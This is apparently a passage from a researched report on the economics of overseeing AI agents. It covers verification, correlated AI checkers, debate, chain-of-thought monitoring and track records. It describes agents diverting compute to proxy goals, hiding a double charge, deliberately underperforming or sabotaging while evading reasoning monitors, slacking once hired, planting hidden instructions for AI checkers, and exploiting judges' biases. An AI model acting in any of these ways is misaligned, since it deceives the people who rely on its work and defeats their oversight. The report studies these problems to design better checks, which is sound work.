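Π is the firm's profit, and m is the fraction of it that people can expect to keep. The second term is the proxy score from the unauthorised task, weighted by ψ. Each further unit diverted adds less to the score, and b₀ determines how quickly these gains shrink. The agent is partly aligned by assumption, because it gives some weight to profit. If it gave none, prices could not influence it.

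Competition restrains diversion through wages. If agents everywhere divert more computing, less is left for real work, and firms want fewer workers. Total output and profit are lower, but because wages also fall, each additional unit of useful computing earns more profit, and each agent gives up more by diverting it.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the probability of an event that destroys part of everyone's output, as when one firm's agent damages systems that other firms also use. The event reduces profits but not the proxy score. When agents expect more diversion elsewhere, they expect firms to keep less of their profit, so honest work becomes less attractive and they divert more themselves. This effect would disappear if the event reduced the proxy score by the same proportion as profits.

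Diversion can be exactly zero even though the agent's goals differ from the owner's. With γ for the contribution of useful computing to output and T for productivity, nobody diverts in one equilibrium if

ψ ≤ γ·T·b₀·A^(γ − 1)

The first unit diverted then adds no more to the proxy score than it costs in profit, and later units add even less to the score. This resembles the case in which Bob's goals differed from Alice's but he opened her box exactly when she would have wanted him to. In Pinter's main example, the limit is 0.020:

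| Weight on the proxy score (ψ) | Possible levels of diversion |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.0167 | Zero |
| About 0.0167 to 0.020 | Zero, or one of two positive levels |
| 0.020 to about 0.0272 | Three positive levels (at 0.023, about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity) |
| Above about 0.0272 | One high level |

In the second row, the same agents may divert nothing or a great deal, depending on what each expects the others to do. Zero diversion is also easier to sustain when capacity is small. Doubling A lowers the limit from 0.020 to about 0.0115, because the last unit of useful computing then earns less.

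Firms may install more capacity than is best for society because none of them accounts for its effect on wages and shared risk. In one example, they install 1.00 units when 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries, the result can reverse, because more capacity for device makers can make software scarcer and more valuable, which draws software agents back to honest work.

To judge how large these effects might be, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to estimate parameters for diversion and its risks in an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, that the probability of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that there is only one equilibrium. But the low diversion was mostly an input, since he had asked the models how much agents would divert without common risk, and the feedback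 from common risk added at most 0.126 percentage points. He also had to assume other parameters. Two of the models' more adverse scenarios imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory, and it isn't evidence about how real agents behave.

### Paying to make diversion less attractive

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only looks finished. Verification of intensity s multiplies the weight on the proxy score by e^(−s), and its cost rises with the square of s.

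More verification reduces diversion, but owners may already be paying for too much verification. If every firm verifies more, agents do more real work, which pushes up wages and leaves each owner with a smaller gain than expected. Without common risk, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less. With common risk, extra verification also makes a common loss less likely, so it can raise or lower welfare overall. But shifting a little money from new capacity to verification raises welfare under the model's conditions, because it reduces diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

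In Pinter's numerical example, owners install about 1.2 units of capacity and choose s = 0.81, which cuts the weight on the proxy score by more than half, but their agents still divert 37% of capacity. Zero diversion at the same capacity would require an s of about 2.85. Verification would then cost about 1.63, which is twelve times what the owners choose to spend and more than the 1.04 that the economy would produce with no diversion.

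## Checking the agent's work

Owners in Pinter's model pay for verification because they can't see how much computing their agents divert. A check's value depends on how much it reveals and how much it costs. In the 1970s, economists worked out how the first factor affects the value of checks on human workers.

### What better observation is worth

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it. Paying by result encourages effort, but an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it, as in the sale of the project, so the best contract is a compromise. If the principal doesn't mind risk, the pay s(x) for a result x satisfies

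1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)

U′ is the value the agent places on a little more money, a is her effort, and λ and μ are constants. f is the probability of each result at that effort, and f_a is how fast this probability changes as effort rises. The last fraction measures how strongly a result suggests that she made the effort, and her pay rises and falls with it.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines a machine's average running time before it breaks down. An owner who could see the effort would pay a flat 0.25, and the average running time would be 1. An owner who sees only the actual running time x pays (1/4 + x/2)², and the average falls to 0.5. Holmstrom's measure of joint welfare drops from 0.75 to about 0.56.

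Suppose the owner has a second indicator, such as the wear on a spare part, that reflects effort as noisily as the running time but has no value in itself. In the same model, including it in the contract removes about 23% of the loss. Nine such indicators would remove about two thirds, if the noise in each is independent of the others.

Holmstrom proved that any information about the agent's effort beyond what the result already reveals, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) summarises related results from the early 1980s, by Gjesdal and by Grossman and Hart, in which more informative signals go with a lower agency cost. Holmstrom's method considers small changes in effort, but a programmer who applies a patch instead of a deep repair makes a large one. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018)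 gives a condition that also covers large changes.

Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is risk-neutral, since the principal can then in effect sell her the project. But this works only if she can bear the losses. The programmer who couldn't pay a penalty earned a rent of 5 for careful work. Suppose a code review approves careful work 90% of the time and careless work 50% of the time, whether or not the repair holds. If the firm pays the bonus only when the repair holds and the reviewer approves, her rent falls to about 2.3.

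These theorems leave out the price of the information, so a signal can have positive value and still not be worth buying. They also assume the signal is used to set pay, which an AI agent doesn't receive. For the booking firm, a check is useful mainly because it lets an engineer reject or fix bad work.

### Results and methods

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes outcome-level monitoring, which examines the finished work, from process-level monitoring, which follows how the agent does it. In the double-charge case, only process-level monitoring would quickly show whether the agent had made the deep repair or the patch.

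Following the agent's process costs more than checking only its result. Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result. It also requires access to the process, which a firm that rents a proprietary agent may not have. If a developer rewards an agent for appearing to follow a good method, that appearance becomes another proxy.

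An outcome check is enough when the result contains everything that matters. If the agent claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, and it makes no difference how the agent found them.

### Where checking is cheaper than doing

Finding those two factors by hand takes much longer than multiplying them. Formal proofs are an extreme case. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once somebody has written it in a formal language, a simple program can confirm every step. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call this easy verification and point out that it lets people use results from systems they don't understand. They also mention protein folding, which fits less well because confirming a predicted structure can take a lot of laboratory work.

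The opposite case is shaky verification, where people can produce something long before they can tell whether it is safe. For example, chemists synthesised thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

| Work | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A program confirms each step | Whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant |
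| A code repair | Automatic tests | Any fault for which nobody wrote a test |
| A company strategy | Results several years later | How another strategy would have done |
| The choice of a research question | The opinion of other experts | Whether a neglected question was more important |

Strategy is hard to check partly because its results take a long time to appear. If the booking firm's agent recommends entering the French market, an analyst can verify its figures for hotel prices in a day. It may take five years to find out whether the recommendation was right, and even then nobody will know how much of the outcome was luck. Catalini and colleagues warn that such work is easy to fake, because a persuasive report and a good first quarter can look like success.

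Research judgement is similarly hard to check. A reviewer can rerun a statistical test in minutes, but judging whether the experiment was the right one to run requires much of the knowledge that the researcher needed to choose it.

### Why checking may not get cheaper as fast as doing

Catalini and colleagues turn this difference into a theory of the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, c_A, with the cost of having a human verify it, c_H:

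c_A = H/(K_C · K) and c_H = w · t/S

H is the complexity of the task, K_C the stock of computing power, and K the stock of relevant knowledge. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result emerges, and S is the expert's experience, which lets her anticipate that truth. The formula includes t even when the active checking is short, because the expert remains answerable for the result until the truth emerges.

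If computing power grows tenfold, the cost of automation falls to a tenth, but nothing in the second formula changes. Suppose a task costs $400 to automate and $100 to have an employee do. Checking an agent's work would cost $60, and the firm will spend at most $50 on checking. After the tenfold growth, automation costs $40, so the firm has a reason to use the agent, but checking is still too expensive. Catalini and colleagues call this combination the runaway risk zone and expect competition to push firms to deploy agents there without checking them.

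Checking an agent's work may become more expensive. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so each check costs twice as much. Experience could also become scarcer, because juniors learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work. If agents take over that work, fewer people will become experts. In the simple version of the model, halving the time people spend on routine practice eventually halves the stock of experience and doubles the cost of a check at a given wage. Simulations could replace some of the lost practice.

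The paper summarises the problem with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that humans can afford to verify. This can mislead. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero, but as few as 30% of all tasks may meet both conditions, in which case half of what agents can do cheaply is too expensive to verify. The paper's other measure, the share of tasks that meet both conditions, avoids this.

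The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate either cost from data. It also assumes that the cost of verification doesn't depend on computing power. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let AI systems do the checking, and the cost of verification then also falls as computing power grows. But they warn that AI checkers create false confidence when they make the same mistakes as the systems they check. The case for a widening gap therefore depends largely on whether the checkers share those mistakes. It also depends on t, which firms can sometimes shorten with better tests or a realistic simulation.

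### Splitting work until someone can check each part

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a principal delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the principal or a specialised agent keeps splitting the task until each part fits an available check, such as a formal proof or an automatic test.

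Suppose the booking firm wants the agent to handle refunds for partly cancelled trips. This is difficult to check as a single job, so the firm could divide it into a function that calculates the amount, a change to the customer's record, and an email. It can then test the function on cancelled trips whose refunds an accountant has worked out, confirm that the record balances, and compare the email with an approved template.

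But even if every part passes its check, the whole may not work. The function might calculate in euros while the record uses dollars. If a job has 20 parts and each is right with probability 99%, independently of the others, all of them are right only 82% of the time, and any of the 190 pairs of parts could also fail to fit together. Someone has to test the assembled system and judge whether the parts cover everything the principal wanted, and that judgement may be as hard to verify as the original task.

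Splitting a job into parts also costs money, because each part needs a specification, a check, and possibly a negotiation over terms. If an engineer reviews 20 parts at $6 each, the firm spends $120 on review for a job that might be worth $200. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect short, low-risk tasks to bypass the procedure.

Tomašev and colleagues note that someone can divide an illicit project into harmless-looking pieces, so that its purpose becomes clear only when the results are combined. People who receive too many approval requests may begin to approve them without looking, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest demanding a written justification only when uncertainty is high. As work passes through more hands, it also becomes harder to say who is responsible for the outcome.

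The paper presents the proposal as a framework and reports no test of it. The framework seems best suited to work that already has clear interfaces and good tests. For the decision about the French market, the firm could verify every figure separately and still have no check on the recommendation.

### What happened to review at one company

Software companies have long had a check of this kind. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most estimates use the 564 developers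 who were active in at least three months.

| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People who reviewed, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
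| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed near 50%, so most of the extra human review consisted of these approvals.

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the percentages apply to the same months as the volumes, there were 310 pull requests later for every 100 before the target. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed grew much faster, from 11 to about 99.

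He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature there.

Two explanations fit these results. The code, or the automated review, may have become reliable enough that the company could sensibly skip many human checks, as in the one-check model. Or defects may have accumulated unnoticed, since finding them was part of the reviewers' job. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects that surface late and code that is hard to maintain. When people did review AI-written changes, the time from first review to approval was about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author, so there is no indication that AI made human review faster.

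It is also uncertain how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. The main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 46% increase at the level of use in April 2026. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

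### AI systems as checkers

The company dealt with its shortage of reviewers mostly by letting AI check AI. This looks promising because checkers are cheap to add. If three checkers each catch 80% of defects and their misses are independent, a defect escapes all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so together they catch 99.2%.

Now suppose 10% of defects are invisible to every checker, perhaps because all of them misread the same ambiguous requirement. To catch 80% overall, each checker must catch eight ninths of the remaining defects. A single checker then looks exactly as good as before, but additional ones achieve much less:

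| Checkers | Caught if misses are independent | Caught if 10% of defects are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 99.99999% | 90.0% |

If checkers share a blind spot that hides 10% of defects, adding more of them can't raise the share caught above 90%. Suppose the booking firm's agent botches 5% of repairs, at a cost of $400 each, and each checker catches 80% of defects. Three independent checkers leave an average loss of 16 cents per repair, whereas three with the shared blind spot leave about $2. To detect the blind spot, the firm has to measure how often the checkers miss the same defects, because measuring each one separately won't reveal it.

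Current models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were accurate overall, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture. The paper acknowledges that some of this agreement could arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a mistake that fools both the agent and its checker is a problem whatever its cause.

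*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent while people rely on them more.

Using a different kind of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models as graders. The two kinds agreed with each other more than their agreement with human labels would predict, and combining them brought only small gains. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could literal readings of the grading rules or unwritten conventions among the human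 graders. The data can't separate these explanations, and the paper tested only two decision models.

Checks that work in entirely different ways are more promising. A test that runs the code, a database rule that rejects unbalanced accounts, and an engineer who knows the customers are less likely to miss the same defects than three language models reading the same code. Each will still miss some defects, and an agent may also influence its checker. For example, the submitted work may contain hidden instructions aimed at an AI checker, which Tomašev and colleagues list as a threat to verification.

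### Debate

A checker weaker than the agent may do better if another strong system helps it find flaws. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges which is more convincing. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 2³⁰ ledger entries, a little over a billion. The first debater states a total, then gives a subtotal for each half of the ledger. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must also be wrong, and the second debater points to it. They then divide that half in the same way. After 30 rounds, a single entry remains, and the judge looks it up. He has settled the dispute with 30 additions and one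 look at the ledger. If the first debater's total was right, she can defend every subtotal.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general guarantee that, with optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE for a judge who works in polynomial time. Such a judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the set of questions such a judge could answer alone or confirm from a written proof.

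"Optimal play" is a strong assumption. The second debater in the ledger dispute has to know which subtotal is wrong, which may require adding up half a billion entries. *The Oversight Game* cites work from 2024 that reduced this burden, with protocols in which the system making the case also needs only polynomial time. The judge must also get the last step right, and the dispute must end in a question whose answer he can look up. An argument about entering the French market may end in a disagreement over how customers will behave, which he can't look up. If both debaters have the same blind spot, neither will raise the objection.

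Experiments have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate using ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Debate helped human judges, but in most settings it did not help weaker AI judges. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% correct, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. If debate had made no difference, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because the experiment covered several settings, neither change is strong evidence by itself.

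In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that weaker language models could oversee stronger ones under some conditions, but not when the difference in ability became too large. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for weak judges whose verdicts serve as rewards. A skilled debater can still learn to exploit a judge's biases, a problem researchers call judge hacking. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the judge makes no mistakes on the final step.

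### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can show how an agent reached its result, and checking it takes little effort because a second model can read it automatically. The booking firm's monitor might find a sentence in which the agent decides to hide the double charge instead of fixing it. But as Kolt noted, the written reasoning may not match what the system is doing.

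OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September, stated that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it avoided detection while deliberately underperforming or carrying out sabotage. According to Gizmodo, the model's longer safety document reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

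OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and in its other evaluations Astra appeared to break safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

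A drop in flags is hard to interpret when monitoring has become less effective. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its tasks, and a monitor without false alarms detects 80% of these shortcuts. The monitor flags 0.8% of all tasks, and about 0.2% of the tasks it passes contain a shortcut. If it detects only 40%, the number of flags halves and the share of passed tasks containing a shortcut triples, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The number of flags therefore can't establish Astra's improvement by itself, but the improvement may still be real, since OpenAI also relied on other evaluations.

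The decline was not entirely unexpected. Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reported that outside safety experts were also worried about Astra's architecture, a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work in internal numbers instead of written words. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard.

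OpenAI still monitors Astra's reasoning whenever the model uses tools in external deployment, which takes significant computing power. It also concluded that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning. The booking firm's logs offer one way, because they record the agent's commands regardless of what the agent writes about them.

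## Repeated delegation and track records

The checks described so far examine one piece of work at a time. A principal who hands over hundreds of similar tasks can also judge the average result. One failed repair doesn't show whether the programmer was careless or unlucky, but luck affects the average less as repairs accumulate. In the early 1980s, economists showed that judging the average can bring agency cost per task close to zero, and under ideal conditions to exactly zero.

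### No-claims discounts

Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, asked why insurers give discounts to clients with few past claims. In their model, a client owns an asset worth 1 and can spend money on care, which lowers the expected damage. The insurer sees the damage but not the care, and every contract covers the damage in full. Under a single contract, the client therefore spends nothing on care, even though some care would save more than it costs. The insurer must charge for the extra damage, and the premium may be so high that the client prefers to go uninsured.

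If an insurer and a client deal with each other every period, the insurer can announce a premium rule in advance. It calculates the expected damage for a client who takes proper care, then adds a margin to set a limit. The client pays a low premium as long as his average past claim stays below that limit. Otherwise he pays a premium so high that he would rather be uninsured, until his average is back within the limit.

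Without a margin, the insurer would keep penalising even a perfectly careful client, because chance repeatedly pushes his average above the expected value. With a fixed margin, he could take slightly too little care forever and keep the discount. Rubinstein and Yaari therefore let the margin shrink slowly. After t contracts, it is

√(2λσ² · ln ln t / t), with λ > 1

where σ² is the variance of the damage under proper care. A theorem in probability, the law of the iterated logarithm, guarantees that a careful client's average exceeds this margin only a finite number of times. Since the margin tends to zero, lasting carelessness doesn't pay either. The client's best response is to take proper care in every period, and both parties receive on average exactly what they would get if the insurer could see the care. Mirrlees needed penalties of unlimited severity to get near this result, whereas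 here an unattractive premium is enough.

Suppose a careful client loses the whole asset in 10% of periods, and λ is 1.1:

| Contracts so far | Highest average claim that keeps the discount | Extra claims this allows in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.66% | 66 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.07% | 721 |

The permitted excess per contract shrinks toward zero, but the total number of extra claims keeps growing. The loss is still zero under the theorem because both parties care only about the long-run average, which doesn't depend on anything that happens in the first million periods.

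### Reviews at intervals

Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, studied a long but finite relationship in which an agent could gain very little by departing from an efficient agreement. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, then allowed for impatience, the tendency of most people to value next month's income more than income ten years away.

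In the later model, the principal pays a flat wage for R tasks and then counts the successes. If the agent has met a quota, a new review period begins. If not, both sides revert for a while to the less efficient deal they would make in a one-off relationship. The quota is the number of successes a diligent agent would expect, minus a margin. The margin has to grow faster than √R so that a diligent agent rarely fails through bad luck. It also has to grow more slowly than R so that the share of work an agent can neglect shrinks as R increases.

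The booking firm's freelance programmer, whose careful repairs hold 90% of the time and whose careless ones hold 30% of the time, could work under such a scheme. Suppose the margin is 0.3 × R^(2/3):

| Repairs per review | Quota | Chance that a careful programmer misses it | Share of careless repairs that would lower her expected result to the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 105 | 1 in 80 | 10% |
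| 1,000 | 870 | About 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 8,000 | 7,080 | About 1 in 190,000 | 2.5% |

Longer reviews are better on both counts, but they postpone the penalty. At 1,000 repairs a year, the longest review takes eight years. If the programmer values next year's money at 80% of this year's, a penalty eight years away has about a sixth of its full weight. Radner proved that a suitable review gets as close to the first best as one likes, provided both parties are patient enough. An AI agent that did 1,000 repairs a day would finish the longest review in eight days, so in this respect the theorem suits AI agents better than people.

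The arrangement needs no binding contract. If the principal stops paying the agreed wage, the agent stops making the agreed effort. (Rubinstein and Yaari's insurer, by contrast, always keeps to its announced rule by assumption.)

Radner also points out some weaknesses. An agent that meets its quota early has no reason to try for the rest of the review period, and neither does one that has fallen hopelessly behind. The theorem establishes only that a good outcome is possible, because if both sides stick to the one-off deal, neither can gain by changing course alone, however patient they are. And the result doesn't extend to some partnerships in which the partners can't observe one another's effort, where even slight impatience keeps them well short of the first best.

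### What the theorems assume

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The agent stays the same | The old record describes a different agent |
| Conditions are stable, and tasks are independent of one another | Luck may not average out |
| The principal can see the results | Neglect that nobody notices doesn't lower the average |
| The agent values its future | A later penalty doesn't deter it |
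| Losses are bounded | One failure can outweigh all the successes |

In Radner's general model, the agent may know things about each task that the principal doesn't. But he notes that his analysis would generally fail if the agent learned something at the start that stayed relevant throughout the relationship. An AI agent's goals could be hidden information of this kind, since they may affect every task and the firm can't observe them.

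### Learning whether to delegate

In Radner's model, the principal knows what a diligent agent would achieve and sets the quota accordingly, but a firm with a new AI agent first has to find out how good the agent is. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as a "delegation bandit". Bandit problems involve choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value. In each round, the principal either delegates or decides herself, and then sees the payoff.

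Herrmann and colleagues used a standard method that always picks the option whose average payoff could plausibly be the highest. An option with few trials has a wide range of plausible values, so the method tries it again, and the range narrows as results come in. In preliminary simulations, the choices converged on the best option.

While a firm is still learning which option is better, it will sometimes choose the wrong one. Regret is the total value lost compared with choosing the best option from the start. Suppose the booking firm's agent and its engineers differ in value by an average of Δ per task. The random error in an average of n results shrinks like 1/√n, so the firm needs roughly 1/Δ² tasks to discover which is better. Each wrong choice loses Δ on average, so the regret from learning is about 1/Δ. This is large if Δ is small, but regret over T tasks can't exceed ΔT. The worst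 case is Δ = 1/√T, where the two limits are equal and regret is about √T.

| Tasks | Total regret | Regret per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

The total cost over a million tasks is thus 1,000 units, or 0.001 units per task. As the number of tasks grows, the cost per task tends to zero, but the total grows without limit. If the difference between the options stays fixed, total regret grows only with the logarithm of T, which is much slower but still unbounded.

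These figures assume that the firm is learning about one kind of work. Suppose instead that the million tasks consist of 100 kinds of job with 10,000 tasks each, and the firm learns nothing about one kind from experience with the others. Each kind then costs 100 units, for a total of 10,000, or 0.01 per task. If a firm keeps giving its agent new kinds of work, its learning cost per task may therefore never fall.

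The method also assumes that the agent's average performance doesn't depend on who is watching, so an agent that worked hard until it got the job and then put in less effort would mislead the firm.

### When the agent learns too

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) allows the agent to learn as well, and drops the assumption of stable conditions. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) builds on this work and gives the example of a university endowment that hires a hedge fund. In each round, the endowment offers a contract, the fund chooses a strategy, and both then see how the investments performed. The market can move in any sequence, even one that an adversary picked to make learning hard.

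The endowment forecasts the market and offers the contract that would be best if the forecast were right. The forecasts have to be calibrated, meaning when the endowment gives a rising market a 70% chance, the market rises about 70% of the time. The endowment ignores what the fund did in earlier rounds, so the fund can't gain by manipulating later contracts. This is almost the opposite of judging a track record, because the endowment learns about the market and relies on the fund to pursue its own interest sensibly.

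Under these conditions, the principal's average shortfall against the best fixed contract tends to zero, though perhaps slowly. In Camara and colleagues' bound, one part of the shortfall shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and the other parts, the shortfall over a million rounds would average about 0.03 per round, or roughly 32,000 in total, compared with 1,000 in the bandit example. Their bounds also grow exponentially with the number of possible states of the world, but Collina and colleagues reduced this growth to linear.

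Both papers also need a limit on what the agent secretly knows. A well-informed agent can meet the standard of low regret with room to spare, so it can still act in ways that harm the principal. If the agent may know more than she does, Camara and colleagues' bound includes an additional loss that doesn't shrink as rounds accumulate. This loss is the difference between her best guaranteed payoff when the agent's information is least favourable to her and when it is most favourable.

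Collina and colleagues proved that an agent's low regret doesn't by itself protect the principal. In one simple setting, any rule under which an agent can always avoid regret also allows some agent to avoid regret while causing the principal a lasting average loss. This is a problem for delegating to AI, because firms often use agents for the information the agents have.

### What a clean record proves

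So far the principal has had failures to count. For serious accidents, she usually has only a record without any. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tasks without failure. If the true rate were any higher, so long a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

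After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If a failure costs $400, the expected loss is at most 40 cents per task, which the firm can ignore. If a failure costs $1 million, the expected loss could be as high as $1,000 per task. Somebody who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would now expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000, or a loss of about $333 per task. A single failure in those 3,000 tasks would raise the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

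In the earlier example, write access to the customer database was worth an extra $30 per task, but losing the database would cost $5 million. Granting access is worthwhile only if the agent destroys the database in fewer than 6 of every million tasks. To establish this from the agent's record alone, the firm would need 500,000 tasks without an accident, which would take 500 years at 1,000 tasks a year.

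Herrmann and colleagues likewise concede that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. This problem doesn't arise in the repeated-agency theorems because the loss in each period is limited. In Rubinstein and Yaari's model, the client can't lose more than the asset is worth, and a new asset is available in the next period. A firm that goes bankrupt after losing its database has no later periods over which to average out the loss.

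The bound also covers only failures that somebody notices. If the booking firm notices one botched repair in five, a record with no noticed failures bounds the failure rate at about 15/n instead of 3/n. Failures are harder to notice in code than in insurance, because clients report damage when they make a claim, while a bad patch can go unnoticed for months.

### Records across model versions

Developers often replace their models within months. If the booking firm gets a new model every six months, each version completes about 500 repairs. Even if a version has no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6%. That means an expected loss of up to $2.40 per task for ordinary repairs, but up to $6,000 per task for work where a failure costs $1 million.

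Replacing models also undermines the result that regret per task vanishes. Suppose a firm's agents do a million tasks, with a new model after every 10,000, and the firm starts learning from scratch each time. If each version adds 100 units of regret, the 100 versions add 10,000 in total, or 0.01 per task. More tasks under the same conditions don't lower this average, because the firm never observes any version for more than 10,000 tasks.

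The old record still has some value, because a new version may share much of its training with the old one. But the new version can differ in the traits that matter, as when OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A vendor may also switch models without telling the firm, which then unknowingly averages the results of two agents.

Running many copies of a model can partly make up for the short time each version is in use. A thousand firms like the booking firm, all using the same model, would together complete 500,000 tasks in six months, enough to settle the database question by the time the next version arrives. But they would have to tell one another about their accidents, which firms are often reluctant to do. Their tasks would also have to be independent. If the 500,000 tasks consist of 5,000 groups of 100 nearly identical cases, and the model either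 handles a whole group correctly or fails throughout, they provide no more evidence than 5,000 separate tasks. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.06%, or an expected loss of $3,000 per task if a failure costs $5 million.

The developer outlasts each of its models and values future sales. Customers who leave after a bad version impose a penalty much like the one in Radner's reviews. A record that spans several versions is therefore mainly evidence about how well the developer trains and tests its models, but it contains few data points. If ten successive versions have had no serious flaw, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious flaw in the next version is about 26%, even if we treat the versions as independent draws from the same process.

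### An agent with no stake in later tasks

A single run of an AI agent may end when its task does, and unless the agent's goals extend beyond that point, it has nothing to lose from a bad review. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) studied games in which some players stay from round to round and others care only about the current one. In every equilibrium, the short-run players do what is best for them in that round, given what the others do, and a principal's patience can't change this.

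By this reasoning, the booking firm can influence such an agent only through conditions that apply during the task, such as its permissions and the checks on its work. The firm can still use the record to choose among agents and decide whether to keep using the model, but the record would then give the agent no reason to behave well.

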